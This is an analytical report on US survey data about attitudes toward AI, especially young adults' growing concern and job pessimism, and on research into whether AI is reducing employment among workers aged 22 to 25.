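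A survey of professional coaches supports the idea that people can use AI without approving of it. In *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025), coaches with negative attitudes toward AI used it less only if they thought it was having little impact. Among those who saw a high impact, disliking AI made no significant difference to use. But coaches are very different from high-school students, and they can usually choose their own tools.

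*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. They seem to have grown more indifferent to AI rather than more hostile, so the study doesn't help explain why young Americans became angrier.

Being compelled to use AI also doesn't easily explain the differences by age. Employed young adults are no more likely than workers aged 30 to 49 to use chatbots for work, yet they are more pessimistic. Within Gen Z, 56% of school students use AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults, but the oldest members are the angriest. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that the anger may come from poorer prospects for entry-level workers. None of these surveys asked young people whether they used AI by choice.

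### Does familiarity reveal faults?

Regular users may also have learned what AI does badly or how it affects them. Gallup found that the share of Gen Z who agreed that AI can help them work faster fell by 10 points, to 56%, and the share who agreed that it can help them learn faster fell by 7 points, to 46%. Eight in ten thought that using AI to finish tasks quickly was at least somewhat likely to make learning harder in the future. More expected AI to hurt than to help their creativity and critical thinking.

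Worry about losing skills is a more plausible reason for the decline than disappointment with chatbots' mistakes, since chatbots became more capable over that year. This worry could grow as chatbots improve, because students have less reason to practice writing when a chatbot writes well. The 30% of young users in Pew's survey who said chatbots hurt their creativity may have had something like this in mind. But Gallup doesn't report these opinions separately for frequent users, so some of the doubt may come from people who rarely use AI.

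Direct evidence on how using AI affects opinions of it is mixed. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users remembered a good experience with generative AI, and most did not remember a bad one. Proficient users had better opinions of it than casual users, which would be unexpected if familiarity mainly revealed faults. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing students, also found more positive attitudes among heavier users. But its college and university students reported that their opinions changed more often and became more critical than those of its high-school students, whose views grew more positive. Some of the older students may have found faults by using AI, even if heavier users were more positive overall.

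Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, argues that experience with AI makes the threat feel more personal. The paper, from the Phoenix Center, a think tank, reanalyzes the answers of about 5,100 workers in Pew's December 2022 survey. It compares workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally with those who didn't. Those who did were more likely to expect a major impact on themselves too, by 40 percentage points among light users of AI and 50 points among heavy users, after adjustment for age, industry and other traits.

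Ford treats these answers as concern, but Pew asked about a "major impact", which could be good or bad. A programmer who expected AI to double her output would have given the same answer as one who expected to lose his job. Pew also ran the survey within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, so most of the heavy users must have been thinking of other kinds of AI. The result shows that people who said they often encountered AI were more likely to think it would affect them, but it is weak evidence about whether using chatbots makes anyone more pessimistic.

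Following the same people over several years would be a better test. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes an American study that followed people through six surveys between September 2024 and July 2025. If people who liked AI in January used it more by March, that would suggest that liking AI leads people to use it. If people who used it heavily in January liked it more by March than their earlier opinion would predict, using it may have reassured them. If they liked it less, they may have noticed its faults or grown tired of it. By January 2026, the researchers had finished collecting the data but were still analyzing it. The surveys also ended too early to help explain the latest rise in young adults' concern.

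## What do Americans expect AI to do to jobs?

In June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Only about three in ten workers worry that AI or other technology will make their own job obsolete. Since 2024, young adults have become much more pessimistic about jobs and more concerned about AI. Their job expectations probably explain only part of the rise in concern.

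### Fewer jobs in the country

Pew Research Center asked people whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference, and they could also say they weren't sure. In June 2026, 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure.

In August 2024, 64% had expected fewer jobs. The share expecting more jobs was already 5% then, so the 7-point increase in pessimism corresponds to smaller shares expecting little difference or feeling unsure. McClain and Park give these figures for the share expecting fewer jobs:

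| Age | August 2024 | June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 points |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 points |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 points |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 points |

The rise among young adults is about twice its 6-point margin of error. The 3-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 is within the margin. The three groups under 65 now have almost the same expectations.

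In May 2026, Gallup found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Among young adults, the share rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, 84% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

More people expect job losses within 10 years than within 20, probably partly because Pew offered a "not sure" option. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

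Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify a time frame. The share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gen Z adults were the most pessimistic generation, at 81%, whereas Pew found young adults no more pessimistic than people aged 30 to 64. It is therefore unclear whether young people are now more pessimistic about jobs than older adults, but Pew and Gallup both found that they have become much more pessimistic than they were.

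Many Americans still expect AI to speed up economic growth. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research firm CivicScience in October. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points. But people who disagreed that AI would create more jobs outnumbered those who agreed by 30 points. Berkowitz describes this as a gap between AI's collective and individual effects, but both statements concern the economy as a whole.

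These questions don't measure how many jobs people expect to disappear, so someone who expects 1% fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects 50% fewer.

### Fear for one's own job

Workers are much less pessimistic about their own prospects. In August 2024, 64% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs. Pew surveyed 5,273 workers two months later, and 32% thought AI in the workplace would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, according to Pew's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025). Another 31% expected little difference and 6% expected more opportunities. Most of the rest had not heard of AI being used at work.

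Even fewer workers expect to lose the job they have. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026. In that survey, 18% thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. The share was 23% among employees whose organization had adopted AI.

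However, workers have recently grown more worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. The figure was between 13% and 17% until 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. The 7-point rise implies that it had slipped to about 20% in 2025.

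The gap between what people expect for the country and what they expect for themselves is especially large among the young. This table shows the Quinnipiac University Poll results for March 2026. The last column shows the share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete.

| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities for people | Concerned about their own job |
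| --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 81% | 26% |
| Millennials | 71% | 34% |
| Gen X | 67% | 25% |
| Baby Boomers | 66% | 35% |
| All adults | 70% | 30% |

If a fifth of the 800 employed respondents were Gen Z, their 26% has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is too wide to conclude that they worry less about their own jobs than other workers do, but the poll provides no evidence that they worry more.

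Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out. Both beliefs can be true. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who expected to keep theirs. Some of those workers may still be too optimistic.

For young people, another explanation is that a question about a worker's current job leaves out students and graduates who are still looking for one. It also misses the concerns of people who plan to change jobs. A 22-year-old barista who hopes to become a paralegal has little reason to fear that AI will replace her at the coffee shop, but she may well wonder whether law firms will still hire beginners.

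Young people seem more worried about AI when asked about their careers than about their current jobs. In September 2025, American University's Sine Institute interviewed 1,214 people aged 18 to 34, and 55% saw AI as a threat to their careers, Axios reported. That is about twice the share of Gen Z workers who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their current job, though the comparison is rough because the wording and age ranges differ. In the Sine Institute poll, 30% of young men and 13% of young women thought AI could help them advance in their careers.

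The link between using AI and worrying about work depends on where people use it. In the Sine Institute poll, 44% of regular users thought AI would limit their job opportunities, compared with 71% of people who had never tried it. The Pew Research Center found the opposite pattern among workers in 2024, when 42% of those who did at least some of their work with AI expected fewer opportunities for themselves, compared with 30% of other workers. Workers who used AI were also more likely to expect more opportunities (15% against 5%).

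Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports a similar result from four rounds of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI several times a week or more were over twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Fear was also greater in AI-exposed occupations, which suggests one reason for the difference. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft contracts at work can see how much of her job it can do, but she would learn little about her job's future by using it to plan meals.

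People who fear for themselves may also be different from those who fear for society. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, measured the two fears separately. People who cared most about status were relatively worried about their own jobs but less worried about society. People who saw work mainly as a transaction were the most worried about society.

### Losing a job, or knowing someone who did

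In the summer 2026 Generation Lab poll, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller. The 27% does not estimate that share, because dozens of people can know about the same lost job.

The poll is compatible with very few people having lost a job to AI. If 3% of people had lost one, and each person knew ten others well enough to have heard about it, 28% would either have lost a job themselves or know someone who had, assuming the losses were spread at random (1 − 0.97¹¹). If only 1% had lost a job, each person would have to know about 30 others for the result to be the same, and most people know more than that.

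The 3% comes from a survey by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who describes it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). YouGov asked 1,250 workers in late July and early August whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 3% said yes. Six percent had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. If the 3% also held for Generation Lab's respondents, only about one in nine of those who answered yes would have lost a job to AI themselves.

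Dixon's figure could be too low or too high. All the respondents had jobs, so the survey missed anyone who was still unemployed after losing one to AI. But YouGov's panel is opt-in, and in such polls a few careless answers can greatly inflate the reported rate of a rare experience. Three percent of this sample is fewer than 40 people. Workers also often can't tell whether AI was the real reason for a layoff, and their friends are even less likely to know.

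### Do job fears explain the rise in concern?

News coverage of Pew's August release connected the two. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributed falling excitement to growing worries about AI's effects on jobs and society, and thought that alarming headlines about job losses were contributing to the mood. Pew's figures by age allow a first test:

| Age | Change in concerned share, 2024–2026 | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 |
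| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +16 points | +12 points |
| 30–49 | +4 points | +8 points |
| 50–64 | −9 points | +3 points |
| 65 and over | No change | +5 points |

At first sight, this is strong support. The age groups come in the same order in both columns, and the correlation between the columns is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Random orders would match only one time in 24.

However, the 2026 levels show almost the opposite pattern. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect fewer jobs and the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Across the four age groups, the correlation between the two shares was about −0.7, though with so few groups, a single unusual one can determine the result. Other changes that were largest among young people, such as their falling trust in how businesses use AI, would also fit the table.

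The theory doesn't fit people aged 50 to 64 well, because they became less concerned without becoming more hopeful about jobs. Job fears may still have raised their concern, but something else must have lowered it by more. The mismatch is smaller for the country as a whole, where the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points and the concerned share by only 1.

There is also a limit to how much of the growing concern the rise in job pessimism could directly explain. If people who expect fewer jobs are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and that likelihood stays the same, concern among young adults would rise only because more of them now expect fewer jobs.

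In June 2026, 73% of young adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 55% were mainly concerned about AI. The link between the two views would be strongest if everyone who was concerned also expected fewer jobs. In that case, 75% of those who expected fewer jobs would be concerned, and none of the others would be. If another 12% of young adults came to expect fewer jobs, the concerned share would then rise by 9 points, not 16. With a more plausible split, in which 63% of those who expected fewer jobs and 33% of the others were concerned, it would rise by less than 4 points.

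On these figures, much of the rise must have come from people whose answer to the jobs question didn't change. Some of them may still have become more worried about jobs. A student who expected a few cashiers to lose work in 2024 might expect mass unemployment in 2026 and give Pew the same answer both times. The increase could also come from worries unrelated to jobs. Sampling error makes the limit uncertain.

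Job fears explain the second half of the rise in young adults' concern better than the first. The share who were concerned rose by 8 points between August 2024 and June 2025, but Gallup found no increase in job pessimism among all adults in 2025. Pew didn't publish an answer to the jobs question for that year. The next 8-point rise coincided with a 13-point increase in the share of young adults who told Gallup they expected fewer jobs. Job fears could also explain the first rise if young adults' expectations had already worsened in 2025 while other people's improved.

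Findings are mixed on whether people who worry about AI's effect on jobs also view AI more negatively. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, cites one in which people who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes toward it. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) cites another, by Kaya and colleagues, in which worries about competition in the labor market did not correlate directly with overall fear of AI. Neither result shows why opinion changed after 2024.

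Pew's published tables allow a much weaker test of whether growing pessimism about jobs explains young adults' rising concern about AI than Pew could run itself. The same people answered both questions in August 2024 and June 2026. The simplest step would be to publish, for both years, the share who are concerned among young adults who expect fewer jobs and among those who don't. If concern rose equally in both groups, growing job pessimism would explain little of the increase.

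A stronger test would match each panel member's answers across the two surveys, to see whether people who switched to expecting fewer jobs became concerned about AI more often than others of the same age, party and level of chatbot use. The analysis might have to include all ages to have enough people, and then check whether the young differed.

Makridis used this kind of design to compare each worker with himself or herself at different times, which removed the influence of stable traits such as a gloomy temperament. Workers scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on job engagement when they thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their jobs than when they didn't.

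Even that design can't fully establish which change came first. A person who comes to dislike AI because of fake videos may then start to believe the worst about its effect on jobs too. An experiment could test whether forecasts of heavy job losses can cause concern by showing one to a randomly chosen group and then asking everyone the concern question. It would not show how much of the real increase in concern such forecasts caused.

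### Do experts expect the same?

In its April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared the public's answers from August 2024 with those of AI experts working in companies, universities and elsewhere. The experts were much less likely to expect fewer jobs overall, but they were not consistently more optimistic about particular occupations:

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | AI experts |
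| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| More jobs overall | 5% | 19% |
| Not much difference overall | 14% | About 33% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |

Many experts evidently expected losses in some occupations and gains in others. 73% of experts also predicted that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. People who work on AI know more about it than most, but they have a stake in its success, and their knowledge of AI doesn't make them experts on labor markets.

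Economists are less certain. In May 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked its panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. With answers weighted by each economist's confidence, almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

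The number of jobs could still fall without raising the unemployment rate. In comments published by the Clark Center, Erik Hurst noted that technologies that displace workers have historically led people to leave the labor force. The economists were more worried about pay. Over half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers. Nearly 70% thought it would make the financial return on education much less certain, which is a particular problem for people still choosing a degree.

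A survey that asked for numerical forecasts found much less disagreement between experts and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They predicted the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The median respondent in every group expected only a small decline, in line with the aging of the population, according to the paper's abstract.

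So when most Americans tell Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs, many of them may have modest losses in mind. The economists did expect participation to fall sharply, from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, if AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030. They attributed about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They gave such rapid progress a 14% chance, but they made that estimate by February 2026 and might well give a higher one now.

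## Is AI reducing employment among young workers?

Since late 2022, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen in occupations exposed to AI and grown in others. AI may well be part of the reason, but economists disagree about how much it has contributed. Total employment has kept growing, and unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They released the first version in August 2025 and a revision a year later, with data to June 2026. The canaries in the title are young workers, who may feel the effects of AI before anyone else does.

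### Payroll records and exposure scores

The data come from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. The main sample contains only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Using a fixed set of firms prevents changes in ADP's client list from being mistaken for hiring or firing, but it leaves out businesses that opened or closed during those years.

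The economists sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed to AI, using scores that another team published in 2024. That team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by chatbots and similar systems. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations. Home health aides are among the least exposed.

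The scores measure what AI could do, not what employers use it for, so a proofreader at a firm that bans chatbots is in the same quintile as one at a firm that uses them heavily.

### What the 19% gap means

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three quintiles (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

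The 19% compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in others, so it is not the share of jobs that disappeared. Suppose a town started with 1,000 workers in this age group, 570 in exposed occupations and 430 in others, about the split in the ADP sample. By June 2026, it would have 507 and 473. The total would be 980, a fall of only 2%, as in the real data.

A change in which jobs young people take could produce the whole gap by itself. Suppose that both kinds of employment would otherwise have shrunk by 2%, to 559 exposed jobs and 421 others. If 52 people then became home health aides or electricians instead of taking exposed jobs, the town would end up with 507 and 473. All 52 would have work, but their choices would widen the gap by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in the others.

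That can't be the full explanation, because young workers also fell behind overall. Employment grew in every older age group in the sample, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40. It also grew about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations.

The study finds no economy-wide displacement of workers. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the quintile most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%.

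### Has the gap grown from 13% to 19%?

The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13%, but that figure measures something different from the 19%. By the simpler method used for the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months.

The 13% came from a model that removes firm-wide shocks. Suppose a software company loses its biggest customer and halves its hiring in every department. Most of its young staff are in exposed occupations, so employment in those occupations falls for a reason unrelated to AI. To avoid counting such cases, the model compares exposure groups within the same firm in the same month:

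log(expected employment) = usual size of this group in this firm + what happened to the whole firm this month + change specific to this exposure group

The term of interest is the last one, which shows whether exposed jobs shrank more than the least exposed jobs at the same employer. This table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25, converted to percentages.

| Version and sample | Fourth quintile | Most exposed quintile |
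| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 version, mostly larger firms | −10% | −11% |
| August 2026 version, same selection rules | −12% | −5%, not statistically significant |
| August 2026 version, more firms included | −11% | −7% |

The headline gap has grown, but the stricter evidence for the most exposed jobs has become weaker. With the original selection rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of jobs has halved, partly because job titles are now better matched to occupations and missing occupation codes have been filled in. Before adjustment for differences between firms, employment in those jobs grew 19 points less than in the least exposed ones, so those differences could account for much of the raw gap.

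The adjusted figures might also understate the effect of AI. If a company hires fewer people of every kind because AI has made it more productive, the adjustment removes that decline along with other firm-wide shocks.

### Less hiring, not more firing

Employment in an occupation can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts, and in a normal year 30 leave and 30 join. If it hires only 20 the next year, it ends up with 90. If it hires 30 but dismisses 10 more than usual, it also ends up with 90. The rate of leaving stays at 30% in the first case but rises to 40% in the second.

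The economists can use ADP's monthly records to tell these cases apart. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that didn't employ them the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm's records. They then divide the 12-month total of each by the headcount at the start of the period.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from hiring, which fell behind in the most exposed occupations. Separation rates have fallen since 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in those occupations as in the least exposed. If employers were replacing their young staff with AI, separation rates in exposed occupations should have risen.

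This pattern would help explain why young people worry more about their careers than about their current jobs. The people most affected are applicants who never receive an offer, and layoff counts don't include them. So far, starting salaries for young workers have no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

### Evidence that AI is involved

The strongest evidence that AI plays a role concerns how people use it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, classifies conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the chatbot. For example, asking for a finished reply to a customer's complaint counts as automating the task, while asking for comments on one's own draft does not.

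Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks. One standard deviation more of that use (a typical difference between occupations) corresponds to about 10 points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the relationship weakens with each older age group. Collaborative use has no significant relationship with young workers' employment.

The economists suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people can learn from textbooks than knowledge they gain through practice. For example, a chatbot can supply the depreciation rules a new accountant knows, but it is less able to supply her manager's knowledge of which clients tend to understate their debts. But occupations that rely on textbook knowledge mostly require a degree, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for education.

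State data support the same conclusion. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude the most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But the two groups of states may differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on the technology industry.

Comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't should be a better test, but two such studies disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't. It also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same age pattern in Denmark but no link to whether employers encouraged AI use. Neither result is decisive. A firm might adopt AI because it already planned to hire fewer people, and Danish employees may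 use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it.

### Interest rates, remote work and overhiring

Several other things changed around the time ChatGPT was released and could also have affected young workers' employment. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. It uses firms with records since 2018, and the margins come from the study's standard errors.

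| What the comparison holds constant | Gap | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | ±8 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | 15 points | ±9 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 points | ±8 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points | ±10 |
| Interest rates, job ads for remote work and degrees together | 8 points | ±11 |

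The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. However, the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and accounting for this sensitivity does not change the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilized and began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

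Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. If this explained the gap, excluding them should shrink it. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap at 19 points in the sample that starts in 2021, and excluding technology firms reduces it to 17.

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. New employees learn a lot from the people sitting near them, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI.

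Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion. CBS News reports that average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. According to The Daily Upside, the researchers attribute 64% of that rise to remote work, or about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points. Few employers used chatbots for at least the first year of the later period, so the study can't rule out a larger effect of AI in 2026.

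Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job ads and found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and got the opposite result. In 2025, the link with AI exposure became stronger when they accounted for remote work, and the negative link with remote work disappeared.

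The two analyses use different data and identify junior staff differently, one by role and the other by age. Neither result is conclusive until someone explains why these differences matter so much. However, jobs that are exposed to AI and hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, have also done worse than less exposed jobs, so remote work is unlikely to be the only cause.

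### Three weaknesses in the evidence

Accounting for education reduces the gap most. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 18 points to 9, which is within the margin of error of zero. It is hard to tell which figure is better. The 18 is closer to the truth if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, because accounting for education then removes part of AI's real effect. The 9 is more accurate if young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic.

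Education can't explain everything, because a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

The timing also makes the decline harder to attribute to AI. During the pandemic, young workers' employment held up much better in exposed occupations, which people could often do from home. By mid-2020, the most exposed quintile had gained 13 points on the least exposed. It had lost that gain by November 2022, and it fell another 17 points behind by June 2026.

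The decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. It averaged a little over 5 points a year before the release (13 points in roughly two and a half years) and a little under 5 points a year afterward (17 points in three and a half years).

The economists reply that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, which the line reached in late 2022. That is a good argument against a simple rebound, but it doesn't rule out another long-running trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, says that non-AI factors probably drove the declines before 2024, in which case AI can't account for the full 19%.

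National data show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, employment of full-time workers aged 22 to 25 grew 1.9 points less in the most exposed quintile of jobs than in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024. The margin of error was about 4 points. In the ADP sample, the difference over the same period was 13.2 points. The table shows the gap by sector, with a minus sign where the most exposed jobs did worse.

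| Sector | Census survey | ADP sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Goods-producing industries | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |

The two sources agree closely on the white-collar industries where people would most expect AI to have an effect. They disagree most on schools, hospitals and government, where the national survey shows exposed jobs growing quickly. The Census Bureau's revised population estimates for 2024 may explain part of that disagreement. When the economists count respondents without weighting them, the national gap grows from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which is still far below ADP's.

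ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. If small new companies are hiring the young people large ones turn away, the sample would miss it. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole United States, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against using it as one. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

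### Is there "zero evidence" of job losses?

On May 29, 2026, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, published *Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses* (2026), a chart of weekly ADP employment data. The claim spread after Fortune covered it three days later. Sløk argues that cheaper technology creates more demand for workers (Burleigh, 2026, *Apollo chief economist says there's 'zero evidence' AI is killing jobs*). He says many firms are hiring experts to help them introduce AI, and that data center construction is pushing up salaries for AI experts.

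Sløk and the Stanford economists both rely on ADP data, and their findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the lab's ADP sample in November 2022, and somewhat over half of them were in the two most exposed quintiles. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers lowers total employment by less than half a percent over three and a half years, which is too little to show up in a chart of all workers.

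Sløk also addresses young people directly in *Busting the AI Youth Unemployment Myth*, which compares unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 with the national rate and finds no sign that AI has raised youth unemployment. It notes that unemployment among recent graduates has risen for men but not clearly for women. This is better evidence on the question. But an unemployment rate counts only people who are out of work and looking for it, so it does not rise when a graduate who wanted to be a programmer takes a job in a shop.

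Layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment because they can overstate or understate it. Burleigh reports that employers linked about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, roughly 4.5% of all US layoffs that year. Some of those cuts probably had other causes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. But if AI mainly reduces hiring, most of its effect would not appear in layoff announcements.

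The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also doubts that AI is responsible. Its *Class of 2026* attributes this to a low rate of hiring in all industries, not only those that employ many graduates. Another post in the series reports that unemployment has risen for young workers with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI (Economic Policy Institute).

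A general hiring slump hurts young people most, since they are the ones trying to enter the workforce. But it doesn't explain why employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell so far behind that of other young workers. AI could also affect people without degrees, since the exposed occupations include receptionists and file clerks.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research thinks AI has had only a small effect on total employment so far but may be partly to blame for the weak job market for graduates.

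Forecasts by technology executives are little help in answering this question. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or badly paid workers. Fortune (2026) reports that by May he was saying people whose jobs are 90% automated will do more of the remaining 10%, and that in June he again warned of lasting job losses. These predictions are about more capable systems, so employment data from 2025 or early 2026 can't confirm or refute them.

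### How are recent graduates doing?

The New York Fed publishes quarterly unemployment figures for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.7% in the fourth, and was still 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In the latest update it fell to 5.2%, the local news site FingerLakes1 reported on November 10 in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

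Underemployment has not improved in the same way. The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if their job doesn't typically require a degree. The share was 42.5% at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020. It fell to 41.5% in early 2026 and was back at 42.5% in the latest update. This is consistent with graduates finding jobs outside the work they trained for. But the share was at least as high in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so these figures don't prove that AI is the reason.

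*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test for 2026. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for new graduates to notice the effects. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school.

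Unemployment among young graduates is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with earlier summers and found no spike. Young graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young workers without degrees.

They then also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching, whom the official unemployment rate leaves out. This made the rate nearly 2 points higher, but they again found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work, which supports Deming's view.

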